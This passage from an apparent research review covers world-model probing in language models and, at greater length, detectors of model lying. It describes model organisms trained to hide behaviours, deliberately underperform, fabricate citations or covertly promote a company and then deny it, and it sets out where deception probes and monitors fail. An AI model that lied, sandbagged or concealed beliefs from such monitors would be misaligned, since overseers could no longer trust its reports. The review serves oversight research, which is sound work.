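The main objection is that text indirectly contains the coordinates. Names of Australian towns appear near words such as "Australians", and names of medieval people appear near medieval vocabulary. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used static word vectors to measure how much information about place and time such associations carry. These vectors assign each word a fixed list of 300 numbers, computed from the words that occur near it, so no network processes the name in context.

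Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with about 0.88 and 0.78 for Llama-2 7B. Barenholtz then tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places or people that share a name. These reached 0.79 for coordinates, about level with Pythia 2.8B, and 0.80 for year of death, about level with Llama-2 7B. This baseline has an advantage because it receives the identity of each place or person and was trained on Wikipedia, the source of many of the names.

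R² is also a poor measure of fine detail. Placing every location at the average coordinates of its country gives an R² of 0.96, higher than Llama-2 70B's score. Within countries, predicted and true latitudes correlated at only 0.35 for Llama-2 7B, 0.20 for Pythia 2.8B and 0.06 for one set of word vectors. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage is mostly in assigning places to the right country and people to the right century.

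One of Barenholtz's own experiments suggests that this conclusion understates how detailed the maps are. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that country membership could predict, then trained new probes on the remainder. Their correlation with latitude within countries rose to 0.55 for Llama-2 7B and 0.47 for Pythia 2.8B. The original probes probably captured less local order because differences between countries dominate the error. Both models therefore contain a finer map than the usual probe recovers, and word vectors accounted for only part of it.

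Greater width does not explain the models' advantage over word vectors either, since reducing their activations to 300 dimensions lowered R² by at most 0.03. But when Barenholtz held out a whole continent at a time, no representation beat guessing the average of the held-out coordinates. Barenholtz tested no model larger than 7B parameters.

The same objection applies to emotion directions. Barenholtz used word vectors alone to separate 12 emotions, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88, in stories that never named the emotion. The stories came from an independent replication of Sofroniew and colleagues' prompt. This result weakens the evidence from decoding but not the evidence from steering Claude's choices.

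### How co-occurrence produces a map

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* extends its explanation of the circle of weekdays to timelines and maps. It again assumes that how much more often than chance two words appear together depends only on the distance between their positions, here in time or space. The paper proves that, under this assumption, the main directions of variation in word vectors are waves over the timeline or map. The waves get weaker as they get finer.

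A linear probe can recover the position by adding up these waves. For example, on a timeline from x = −1 to x = 1, the wave sin(πx/2) rises steadily, and a probe that uses only this wave has an R² of 0.986, so a probe can be highly accurate even if the model has no separate internal coordinate for position.

Finer waves add detail. With r directions available, the paper's upper bound on the squared error falls roughly as

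r^(−1/D)

where D is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. Halving the bound takes twice as many directions for dates and four times as many for places. A larger model might therefore give more accurate coordinates simply by retaining more of the weak, fine waves, without any new kind of world model.

Waves also complicate the tests on held-out regions. A wave that is nearly straight across Europe and Asia can bend across the Americas. A linear probe fitted to one region could then fail on the other, so the failure on unseen continents does not prove that the model lacks a full map.

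The geometry can arise without sentences that state it directly. When the researchers removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics of Wikipedia, the months still formed a circle in the correct order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" link each month to its season, and many such links together are enough to reproduce the circle.

A model can use a map even if it inherited that map from word statistics. Models calculate with the circle of weekdays, for example, even though co-occurrence can explain its shape. To test whether a model uses its map, researchers could shift the activation for a city eastwards and check whether the model's answers about distances and directions change to match. To test whether a model goes beyond associations, Barenholtz recommends items whose described location differs from what the surrounding words suggest. A text might mention an invented island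 1,400 kilometres west of Lisbon. A model that relies on associations with "Lisbon" should place the island near mainland Portugal, while one that combines the distance and direction should place it near the Azores.

### Accurate predictions from incoherent models

A model can predict well and have a decodable state but still fail to keep that state coherent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with random changes to street lengths, or random walks.

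Checking whether a model's next move is legal is a weak test of whether it tracks the board. The paper illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 on a grid 1,000 rows high, in which players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. Each column stays open until it is full, so a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves in over 99% of positions without tracking the board.

Vafa and colleagues therefore added two tests of longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different states and a continuation is possible from only one of them, the model should accept it only after the route to that state. The last column of the table shows how often a route remained valid when the researchers replaced 10% of the model's turns with random legal ones.

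| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection decoded | Same state recognised | Different states distinguished | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A linear probe could read the current intersection in over 90% of cases in all three models, yet two of them failed after a few detours. The maps that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the models' routes contained physically impossible streets. Model size does not explain the differences. The model trained on shortest paths had 89 million parameters and failed, but so did one of the two models with 1.5 billion. The other, which did best, was trained on random walks, which cover many more situations than efficient routes do. Training data had the same effect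 in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed these tests and an identical one trained on championship games did badly.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined whether models reuse a world model on new tasks. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

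m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The transformer's answers instead implied a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

For Othello, the researchers fine-tuned networks on small datasets that gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. A network that generalises from the board should give the same label to different move lists that lead to the same position. The transformer scored 0.703 on this test after training on Othello moves and 0.708 when it started from random weights. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board, the boards it got wrong often had the same legal moves as the real ones. It had apparently kept enough information about the board to choose a move but lost some of the rest.

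This is consistent with the interventions on Othello-GPT, in which editing the board state changes the moves the model predicts as legal, the task it was trained for. The later experiments show that a network may not rely on the same state when it learns something new.

### Accuracy, coherence and use in larger models

The evidence for improvement with size is strongest for the accuracy of decoded coordinates and dates. For coherence, the closest comparison comes from logic puzzles that Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave to ordinary language models. In each puzzle, three people sit in three chairs, and the state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still allow. The tests are the same as for Manhattan.

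| Model | Puzzles solved | Same state recognised | Different states distinguished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The larger Llama model was much better than the smaller one at distinguishing different states, but its gain in recognising identical ones is within the sampling error. The Qwen models show the reverse. The paper's text says that no model exceeded 0.40 at recognising identical states, but the paper also reports 0.53 for the larger Qwen model. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but was no more coherent than several weaker models. All of these models are at least two years old, so the scores do not describe current systems.

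Other studies find no simple effect of size on the form of the representation. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) examined how five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters represent several time variables at once. Two measures of the geometry had correlations of only 0.10 and 0.20 with size. *The Other Mind* (2025), however, found that the 1B and 3B Llama models mainly encoded the distance between years on a logarithmic scale, while the 8B and 70B models also encoded distance relative to a reference point. Qwen models followed a different pattern.

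The apparent model size needed to track objects in a story, such as which item is in which box, has depended heavily on the task and the training data. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) recounts that text-only models of up to 175 billion parameters failed an earlier test, and that a later study found robust tracking at 13 billion parameters after extra training on code. Using naturalistic stories, the 2026 paper itself finds the ability in models with fewer than 1 billion parameters.

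A model can also answer such questions without maintaining a complete state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compared probes for the contents of every box with probes for only the box in the question. It describes the models' tracking as non-incremental, meaning that they gather the relevant information once the question identifies it. A monitor that looks for a full world state halfway through a text could therefore find nothing, even if the model later answers correctly.

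The evidence that models use these representations is the weakest. In *GPSBench* (2026), models had good coarse knowledge of geography, but given a city's name and latitude, they supplied the right longitude only 8.3% of the time on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 12.4% of the time. Accurate decoding from activations evidently does not guarantee precise answers. The study of time variables in Qwen3 is one of the few to test interventions at several model sizes. Removing the directions for one variable had a selective effect in all five models, so even the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, appears to use them.

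## Whether lying is easier to detect in larger models

A model can represent that Paris is in France and still write that it is in Italy. A detector that reads activations might pick up this mismatch even when the text doesn't reveal the lie. Researchers have tested such detectors on models from under 1 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. When a prompt tells the model to lie, detection mostly improves with capability. Lies instilled by training are much harder to detect. It is also unclear whether detection improves because more capable models represent lying in a more organised way or because they lie more clearly.

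### What counts as a lie

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use a similar definition but also count statements that the model believes are false but happen to be true. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive or covers statements that are true but misleading.

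Detecting lies is hard mainly because it is difficult to establish what a model believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the words by reflex, without representing them as false.

*Telling FIBS* accepts several kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact. The conversation may state the fact, for example in the result of a tool the model has just used. The model may reliably give the true answer when nothing pushes it towards the false one. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact.

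Such evidence can mislead because a model prompted to role-play, for instance, may adopt the false belief along with the role. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The makers of one family wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", meaning deliberately underperforming.

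Confessions are unreliable too. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours it did not have, it confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. In an existing set of lies told under pressure, an automated check disagreed with the supposedly correct answer for 34% of the samples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest.

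Testing lie detection also involves a circularity, because researchers must detect a model organism's belief by some other method to show that it is lying. Tests can therefore include only lies that at least one method already exposes.

### A calibration error in a well-known probe

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe trained on simple examples could catch deception in more realistic settings, such as a model concealing insider trading. One of its two training sets contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other contains responses to role-playing scenarios.

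In the version that Cooney and colleagues rebuilt, each example has an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by a factual statement with its last five words removed. The probe learns from the last five remaining tokens, so it has to detect the effect of the instruction before the statement is complete. A response's score is the average of the probe's scores for all its tokens.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary chat responses. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The code pooled the tokens of all the ordinary responses and set the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceed, when it should have used the score that 1% of responses exceed. With the correct threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses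 on the role-playing test, down from 96%.

Basing the threshold on tokens rather than responses can change which lies are caught, because long responses contribute more tokens than short ones. Suppose 98 ordinary responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 0.8. Only 0.05% of the tokens score 0.8, so the token-based threshold is 0.1. But 2% of the responses average 0.8, so a threshold that flags at most 1% of responses must be at least that high. The token-based threshold would catch a lie that scores 0.5, but the response-based threshold would miss it. The choice of threshold does not affect the probe's AUROC.

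Apollo Research, which developed the probe, also compared it with GPT-4o reading the transcript, and the best probes did about as well as GPT-4o. The probe sometimes raised a false alarm when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception, and some of its other errors had no obvious explanation.

### Four detectors on 31 models

Cooney and colleagues trained and tested detectors on 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The lies were wrong answers to trivia questions. For each question, they took one answer given after an instruction to be honest and one given after a prompt that used pressure, role-play or a direct order to encourage lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The test used 64 prompts of each type and about 5,000 answers. Half the lying prompts also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged.

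The four detectors use different evidence:

- The Apollo probe averages a linear or small nonlinear classifier's scores over the tokens of the answer, as described above.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation at "yes" or "no". Its training examples include honest models, liars who confess and liars who deny it, so a "no" can come from an honest model or from a liar.
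- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie. It uses only the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each question.
- The reasoning judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the answer and any reasoning that precedes it, but not the instruction to lie, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

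Cooney and colleagues found that the balanced accuracy of all four detectors tended to rise with a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several capability tests. The rank correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, and all were significant. The team chose each probe's layer and type using separate questions and prompts, which limits the advantage that deeper models get from having more layers to try.

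| Capability index | Models | Apollo | Did-You-Lie | Unrelated questions | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 20 to 39 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 40 and above | 11 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The averages for unrelated questions exclude three models whose reasoning could not be switched off. These trends relate to capability, and results for individual models show that parameter count is a poor proxy for it.

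| Model | Capability index | Apollo | Did-You-Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 14B | 16 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2.6 (1T) | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Two Qwen models from successive generations, each with about 4 billion parameters, differ by 25 points on the Apollo probe. Both probes do worse on Kimi K2.6, which has 1 trillion parameters, than on the newer 4B model. Within Qwen3, scores rise up to 14B and then fall at 32B. Training differences between these models evidently affect the scores at least as much as size does.

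### Lies instilled by training

A model can hide a goal it acquired in training without a prompt telling it to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe mixed earlier evidence on whether probes can detect this. Simple probes detected "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave in response to a trigger, but other researchers found these probes ineffective on a more realistic model trained with an imperfect reward signal.

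Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms from Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B. Each has one of seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, assuming that the user is a woman, or giving wrong answers to maths questions in English but not in other languages. The team wrote a prompt describing each behaviour and had the base model respond with that prompt in place. Another model made small corrections to the responses, and the team then trained the base model on the corrected responses without the prompt. Each organism mentions its behaviour in its reasoning but denies it in its answer.

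The researchers kept only denials in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Because training had taught the models to write such reasoning, the researchers also looked for signs of the belief in unfamiliar tasks. One task was to translate "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms built on Qwen3.6 27B acted on the gender they had been trained to assume in 78% of such tasks, compared with 60% for those built on Qwen3.5 27B. On unfamiliar maths questions, the organisms that underperform in maths reasoned about underperforming 94% of the time.

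The table shows median scores for prompted lying and for the model organisms.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained-in | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The paper says the prompted scores come from the same base models, but its detailed results list different scores for those two models, with balanced accuracies of 0.95 and 0.84 for Apollo, 0.93 and 0.88 for Did-You-Lie, and 0.76 and 0.80 for unrelated questions. The drop is large with either set of figures.

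Part of the drop comes from the threshold. If the scores of lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would have a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best threshold. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, it would catch fewer than one lie in ten, and its balanced accuracy would be only 0.54. The Apollo probe may therefore separate lies from honest answers moderately well, even though its balanced accuracy is 0.52 at the threshold used. The Did-You-Lie probe has the same AUROC, and its balanced accuracy of 0.65 is close to the maximum of 0.68 under this assumption.

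Cooney and colleagues also gave the original gender prompts to an ordinary Qwen3.5 27B to separate the effect of training from that of the behaviour. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still performed near chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so their failure on the gender organisms isn't specific to lying that was trained in. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its weaker performance on the trained models is probably due to the training.

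The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the model organisms, far above the other detectors, but the experiment favours it. The judge reads the model's reasoning, and the team selected only lies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief. The test would have excluded a model that also concealed its belief in its reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that none of these detectors can support a confident claim about what a model believes, though some could contribute to a broader audit.

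### Probes that read several layers

The weak results on trained-in lying are partly due to weak probes. *Telling FIBS* trained new probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. About half of the conversations contain a false statement that the model should recognise as false. The most flexible of these probes, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across six layers and every token of the last exchange.

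On seven model organisms that Cooney and colleagues built on Qwen3.6 27B, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. Single-layer linear probes trained on the same conversations as the axial probe scored between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The axial probe's design and the rest of the setup, including the training data, therefore both seem to have helped, although the two studies also used different questions and honest answers.

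These scores come from conversations that still contained the organism's reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning and asked "Did you respond truthfully?", the axial probe's median AUROC on the same seven organisms was 0.90. But at a false-positive rate of 2%, the median catch rate for lies was only 40% across these seven and an eighth organism that the researchers trained themselves.

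That eighth organism shows how a belief can depend on context. It secretly promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when its prompt says the user is an enterprise customer. The probe separated its false denials to enterprise customers from honest answers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). The organism does not promote the company to free users, and when it made the same kind of denial to them, the AUROC was 0.745 and the probe flagged only 2% of these denials.

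The maths organism may be a similar case. The axial probe's AUROC on its denials was 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained one of its deliberately wrong answers. The organism might not represent itself as underperforming until it has done so, in which case the probe would have nothing to detect before then.

### Accuracy and the number of directions in Qwen models

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) compared four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two DeepSeek models, with 1.5 and 7 billion, that had further training for reasoning. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and the study used linear probes to distinguish the two kinds of argument from the activation at the last token. Probe accuracy was near chance at 1.5B and about 80% for the 7B and 14B Qwen models. It exceeded 90% for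 the 7B DeepSeek model, so reasoning training raised accuracy at the same size.

The forum post *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* reports an informal test in which probes also detected deception better in larger Llama models. On the dataset they were trained on, the probes' AUROC rose from 0.863 in a 1B model to 0.908 at 3B and 0.936 at 8B, but they failed on other datasets.

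Boxo and colleagues counted how many directions carry information about deception. They trained a probe, removed its direction from all the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. It took about 20 rounds for Qwen 3B and nearly 100 for Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B.

This does not mean that the larger models have 100 separate representations of deception, because the method can need several rounds to erase just one. Suppose deception is the concept in the earlier two-dimensional example of probes. An unrelated feature overlaps with the concept's direction, (1, 0), so logistic regression separates the classes along (1, −1). Once that direction is removed, activations differ only along (1, 1), where the deceptive ones lie at 5 and −3 and the honest ones at 3 and −5 (up to a constant factor). A new probe still ranks three of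 the four pairs correctly, so the method needs a second round even though the concept has only one direction. More overlapping features, or more dimensions to spread them over, could require many more rounds. The count does show that removing one probe's direction does not remove the information.

### Whether clearer lies explain the trend

Detection could improve with size because larger models produce better examples of lying. In *Caught in the Act*, 66.5% of the responses from Qwen 1.5B were classified as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for Qwen 14B. Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions. If they had instead labelled every requested lie as deceptive, and labelled every honest response correctly, even a perfect detector would have reached a balanced accuracy of only 83% on the smaller model and 90% on the larger one. Mislabelling can therefore explain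 only a few points of the increase from about 50% to 80%.

Differences in what the models know may explain more of it. The filters checked whether a question tested factual recall and whether the argument supported the assigned answer, but not whether the model knew the right answer. A small model that argues for a wrong answer may believe that answer. Cooney and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each model's knowledge first.

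Another reason for doubt is that the reasoning judge's accuracy also rises with capability, even though it never sees activations, so the transcripts of more capable models must contain clearer signs of lying. Much of the judge's rise occurs because three models in the lowest band, Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemma 3 models, write no reasoning for it to read. It scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on them. Without them, the average for that band is 0.91 instead of 0.81, which still leaves a smaller rise to 0.96 in the highest band.

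Larger models may also be better at admitting a lie when asked. *Telling FIBS* gave models multiple-choice questions that they had answered the same way all ten times, then added a hint that the answer key listed a different option. If a model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the key, the response counted as deceptive. The researchers then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key. From Qwen3.5 9B upwards, the axial probe identified the deceptive responses almost perfectly, but so did a score based only on the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no". The probe was more useful on some of the weaker models, including Qwen3.5 2B. In the stronger models, the probe's success does not show that activations contain more information about the lie than the model's own answer does.

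Probe design also complicates the comparison. When *Telling FIBS* tested models carrying out hidden tasks, the four probe designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another on most of the larger models. On Kimi K3, the largest at 2.8 trillion parameters, the two designs that read across layers and tokens reached 0.98, while an average of single-layer linear probes reached 0.89. A researcher using only the linear probes could mistakenly conclude that deception becomes harder to detect at that size. The gap may be specific to Kimi K3, since it did not appear in the largest Qwen3.5 and Nemotron models, which have 397 and 550 billion parameters.

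### The same lies shown to every model

Having every model read the same text can rule out differences in the lies themselves. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion. Each example contains background facts given to an assistant, one of them sensitive, followed by a question and two prewritten responses, one truthful and one deceptive. A linear probe reads the model's middle layer at the end of the response.

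The probe's AUROC tended to rise with model size, more clearly for Llama than for Qwen. The models did not write the responses, so larger models' skill at lying cannot explain the rise. But the AUROC exceeded 0.98 in every model, which left little room for improvement and means that even the smallest models represented most of the information needed to detect lying.

The probe may also have relied on something simpler than a belief about lying. The background facts are in the prompt, so a model only has to represent that a response conflicts with them or leaves something out. In their summary of the study, which FAR.AI ran, Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that monitors reading the text would outperform the probes here.

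The study's most prominent result comes from training models on the preferences of two reviewers. A reliable reviewer judged the responses that the probe flagged as suspicious, and a less reliable one judged the rest. With the probe set to catch 99% of lies during training, the share of the trained model's responses that were both deceptive and undetected fell from 34% at 1B parameters to 14% at 405B.

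That is good news for oversight, but the rate of undetected deception depends on how often a model lies as well as how often the detector catches it. If a model lies in 40% of its responses and the detector misses half of the lies, 20% of responses contain undetected lies. If a larger model lies in only 20% of its responses and the detector still misses half, the figure falls to 10%. The larger models in this study started the final stage of training with lower rates of undetected deception, and this starting rate predicted the final one.

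### Trained-in falsehoods in models of different sizes

The closest thing to a size comparison for trained-in lying comes from political censorship. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive topics even when the prompt doesn't tell them to. *Telling FIBS* put 90 questions on such topics to Kimi K3 and five Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters. Another model judged which answers were false. With a follow-up question, the probes had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.80 on the 2B model and at least 0.98 on every larger one.

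The jump between 2B and 9B is striking, but the labels show only whether an answer is false, not whether the model believed it. A 2B model may repeat a false claim because it never learned the true one, in which case it isn't lying. The researchers also used only answers that the judge rated as clearly false or clearly truthful, which excluded 81% to 92% of answers, depending on the model. The truthful answers they kept came from between 2 and 22 questions per model, so a probe could have separated some of the answers by topic rather than by truthfulness.

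None of these studies tests models of different sizes that were trained to lie and whose beliefs were verified. Cooney and colleagues' model organisms all have 27 billion parameters, as does the one about Bird Labs. Researchers could train the same hidden behaviours into small and large models from one family, check that the belief affects each model's behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, and compare how well probes detect lying at the same false-positive rate.

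## Whether a deception probe works outside its training setting

A company that wants to monitor a model for deception can't collect examples of the lies it most needs to catch. It has to train a probe on lies that researchers can produce at will, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, and hope the probe catches other kinds too. That would work if all deception shifted activations along one shared direction. But in most tests, probes lose much of their accuracy on new kinds of lies, and some score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

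### New topics and new styles

Changing only the topic is an easy test for a deception probe. In *Rift* (2026), probes for Qwen2.5 1.5B trained on lies about one topic (geography, science or history) perfectly separated lies from honest answers on the other two. But all the examples used the same prompt template, and the paper warns that the probes may have learned to recognise the template.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, changed the style instead. Kumar told the four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. Linear probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 at every size. Kumar then had the models answer in eight other styles, including pirate speech, Shakespearean English and sarcasm. The table shows average AUROCs for the two sizes for which Kumar also trained probes on varied styles.

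| Training examples | Test examples | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral style | Eight other styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral and four other styles | The remaining four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

When the probe is trained on neutral examples, deception seems harder to detect in the larger model. With varied training examples, the difference disappears, even though the probe was not trained on the test styles. Both models therefore represent something that separates the two classes in every style, but the original probes did not capture it. When training examples are almost perfectly separable, many directions fit them equally well, and a wider model has more such directions. The neutral examples do not favour the ones that also work on pirate speech. Kumar concludes that the apparent worsening with size came from narrow training data. The remaining difference of 0.004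 is far too small to suggest that transfer improves with size.

### Tests for a single direction

Kumar tested whether one direction is enough by training a linear classifier on only the few dimensions in which activations varied most.

| Dimensions kept | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
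| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

The table shows only that deception is not the largest source of variation in the activations, and it shows no steady change with model size. Kumar takes the first row as evidence against a single deception direction, but this does not follow, because the dimension with the most variance need not be the one that best separates the classes. The original probes were almost perfect, and each used just one direction.

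Transfer between datasets is a better test. Kumar also used role-playing scenarios and MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when asked neutrally. If a single direction represented deception in all three datasets, a probe trained on one should work on the others. Kumar set the passing mark in advance at an AUROC of 0.90, which the probes did not reach. The best layer for detecting deception might differ between datasets, so Kumar retrained the probes for the 12B and 27B models at the best layer for the target dataset. Their AUROCs fell slightly, by 0.048 and 0.028 respectively.

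Kumar also tested whether the probes were detecting the model's uncertainty about its next token. Lying might make a model less certain, which would raise the entropy of its predictions:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. Probe scores never had a correlation with entropy stronger than 0.454, and removing everything that entropy could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. Uncertainty therefore explains very little of the probes' success.

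The instruction to lie is a more likely explanation for the probes' high scores. Between 29% and 41% of the factual answers labelled deceptive may have been true, because the models sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction. With these labels, a perfect detector of false answers would have an AUROC of only about 0.80 to 0.86. Probes that score 0.998 must be detecting the instruction, or an intention that follows from it, whether or not the model went on to lie.

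### What a reversed score reveals

The informal test that found better detection in larger Llama models also measured transfer between three of the datasets released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which cover role-playing, concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters processed the same responses, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 when training and test examples came from the same dataset, but the average over 30 tests was 0.468 when they came from different datasets.

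That average hides some strong results in the wrong direction. Probes trained on role-playing had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, in all five models. To see what this implies, let θ be the probe's direction, Δ the shift from the average honest activation to the average deceptive one in the new dataset, and σ the standard deviation of scores within each class. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

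AUROC = Φ(θ·Δ / (√2·σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.5 means that Δ is at right angles to the probe's direction. A lower value means that Δ points partly the opposite way. At 0.157, honest responses score 1.4 standard deviations higher than deceptive ones on average. Reversing the probe would raise its AUROC to 0.843, but a monitor's operator would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know that reversal was necessary.

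A deception probe's scores can reverse on another dataset even if the two datasets share a deception direction. A second feature may outweigh the shared direction and change sign between the datasets, as happens with truth probes and negated statements. Training on both datasets would then cancel that feature.

In the sandbagging dataset, the question's subject is an obvious candidate for such a feature. Nearly all the deceptive responses answer questions about hazardous subjects, and nearly all the honest ones answer general-knowledge questions. Classifying responses as deceptive or honest using only which set the question came from gives an AUROC of 0.946. The choice of tokens also affects the transfer score. In Llama 3.2 3B, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.58 when the probe was trained and tested on the last four tokens of each response instead of the whole response. These scores are therefore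 weak evidence about deception itself.

### Benchmarks with several kinds of lies

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on more varied lies. It classifies lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the belief involved is about, such as the world or the model itself. Detectors often failed to transfer between types, particularly when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) used four of the benchmark's datasets to test Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The table gives AUROCs at layers 20% and 66% of the way through the model.

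| Lie | Logistic probe trained on other data | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about being a human or an AI | 0.76, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Denial of knowing the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denial of knowing a hazardous procedure | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

The two columns are not fully comparable, because the probes in the last column are applied to the model's reply to a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive. The results still show that the activations contain information that the transferred probes miss. Nonlinear probes did no better on average, and in a separate test on Gemma 2 27B, sparse autoencoder features worked about as well as ordinary activations. The training data seems to limit performance more than the type of probe does.

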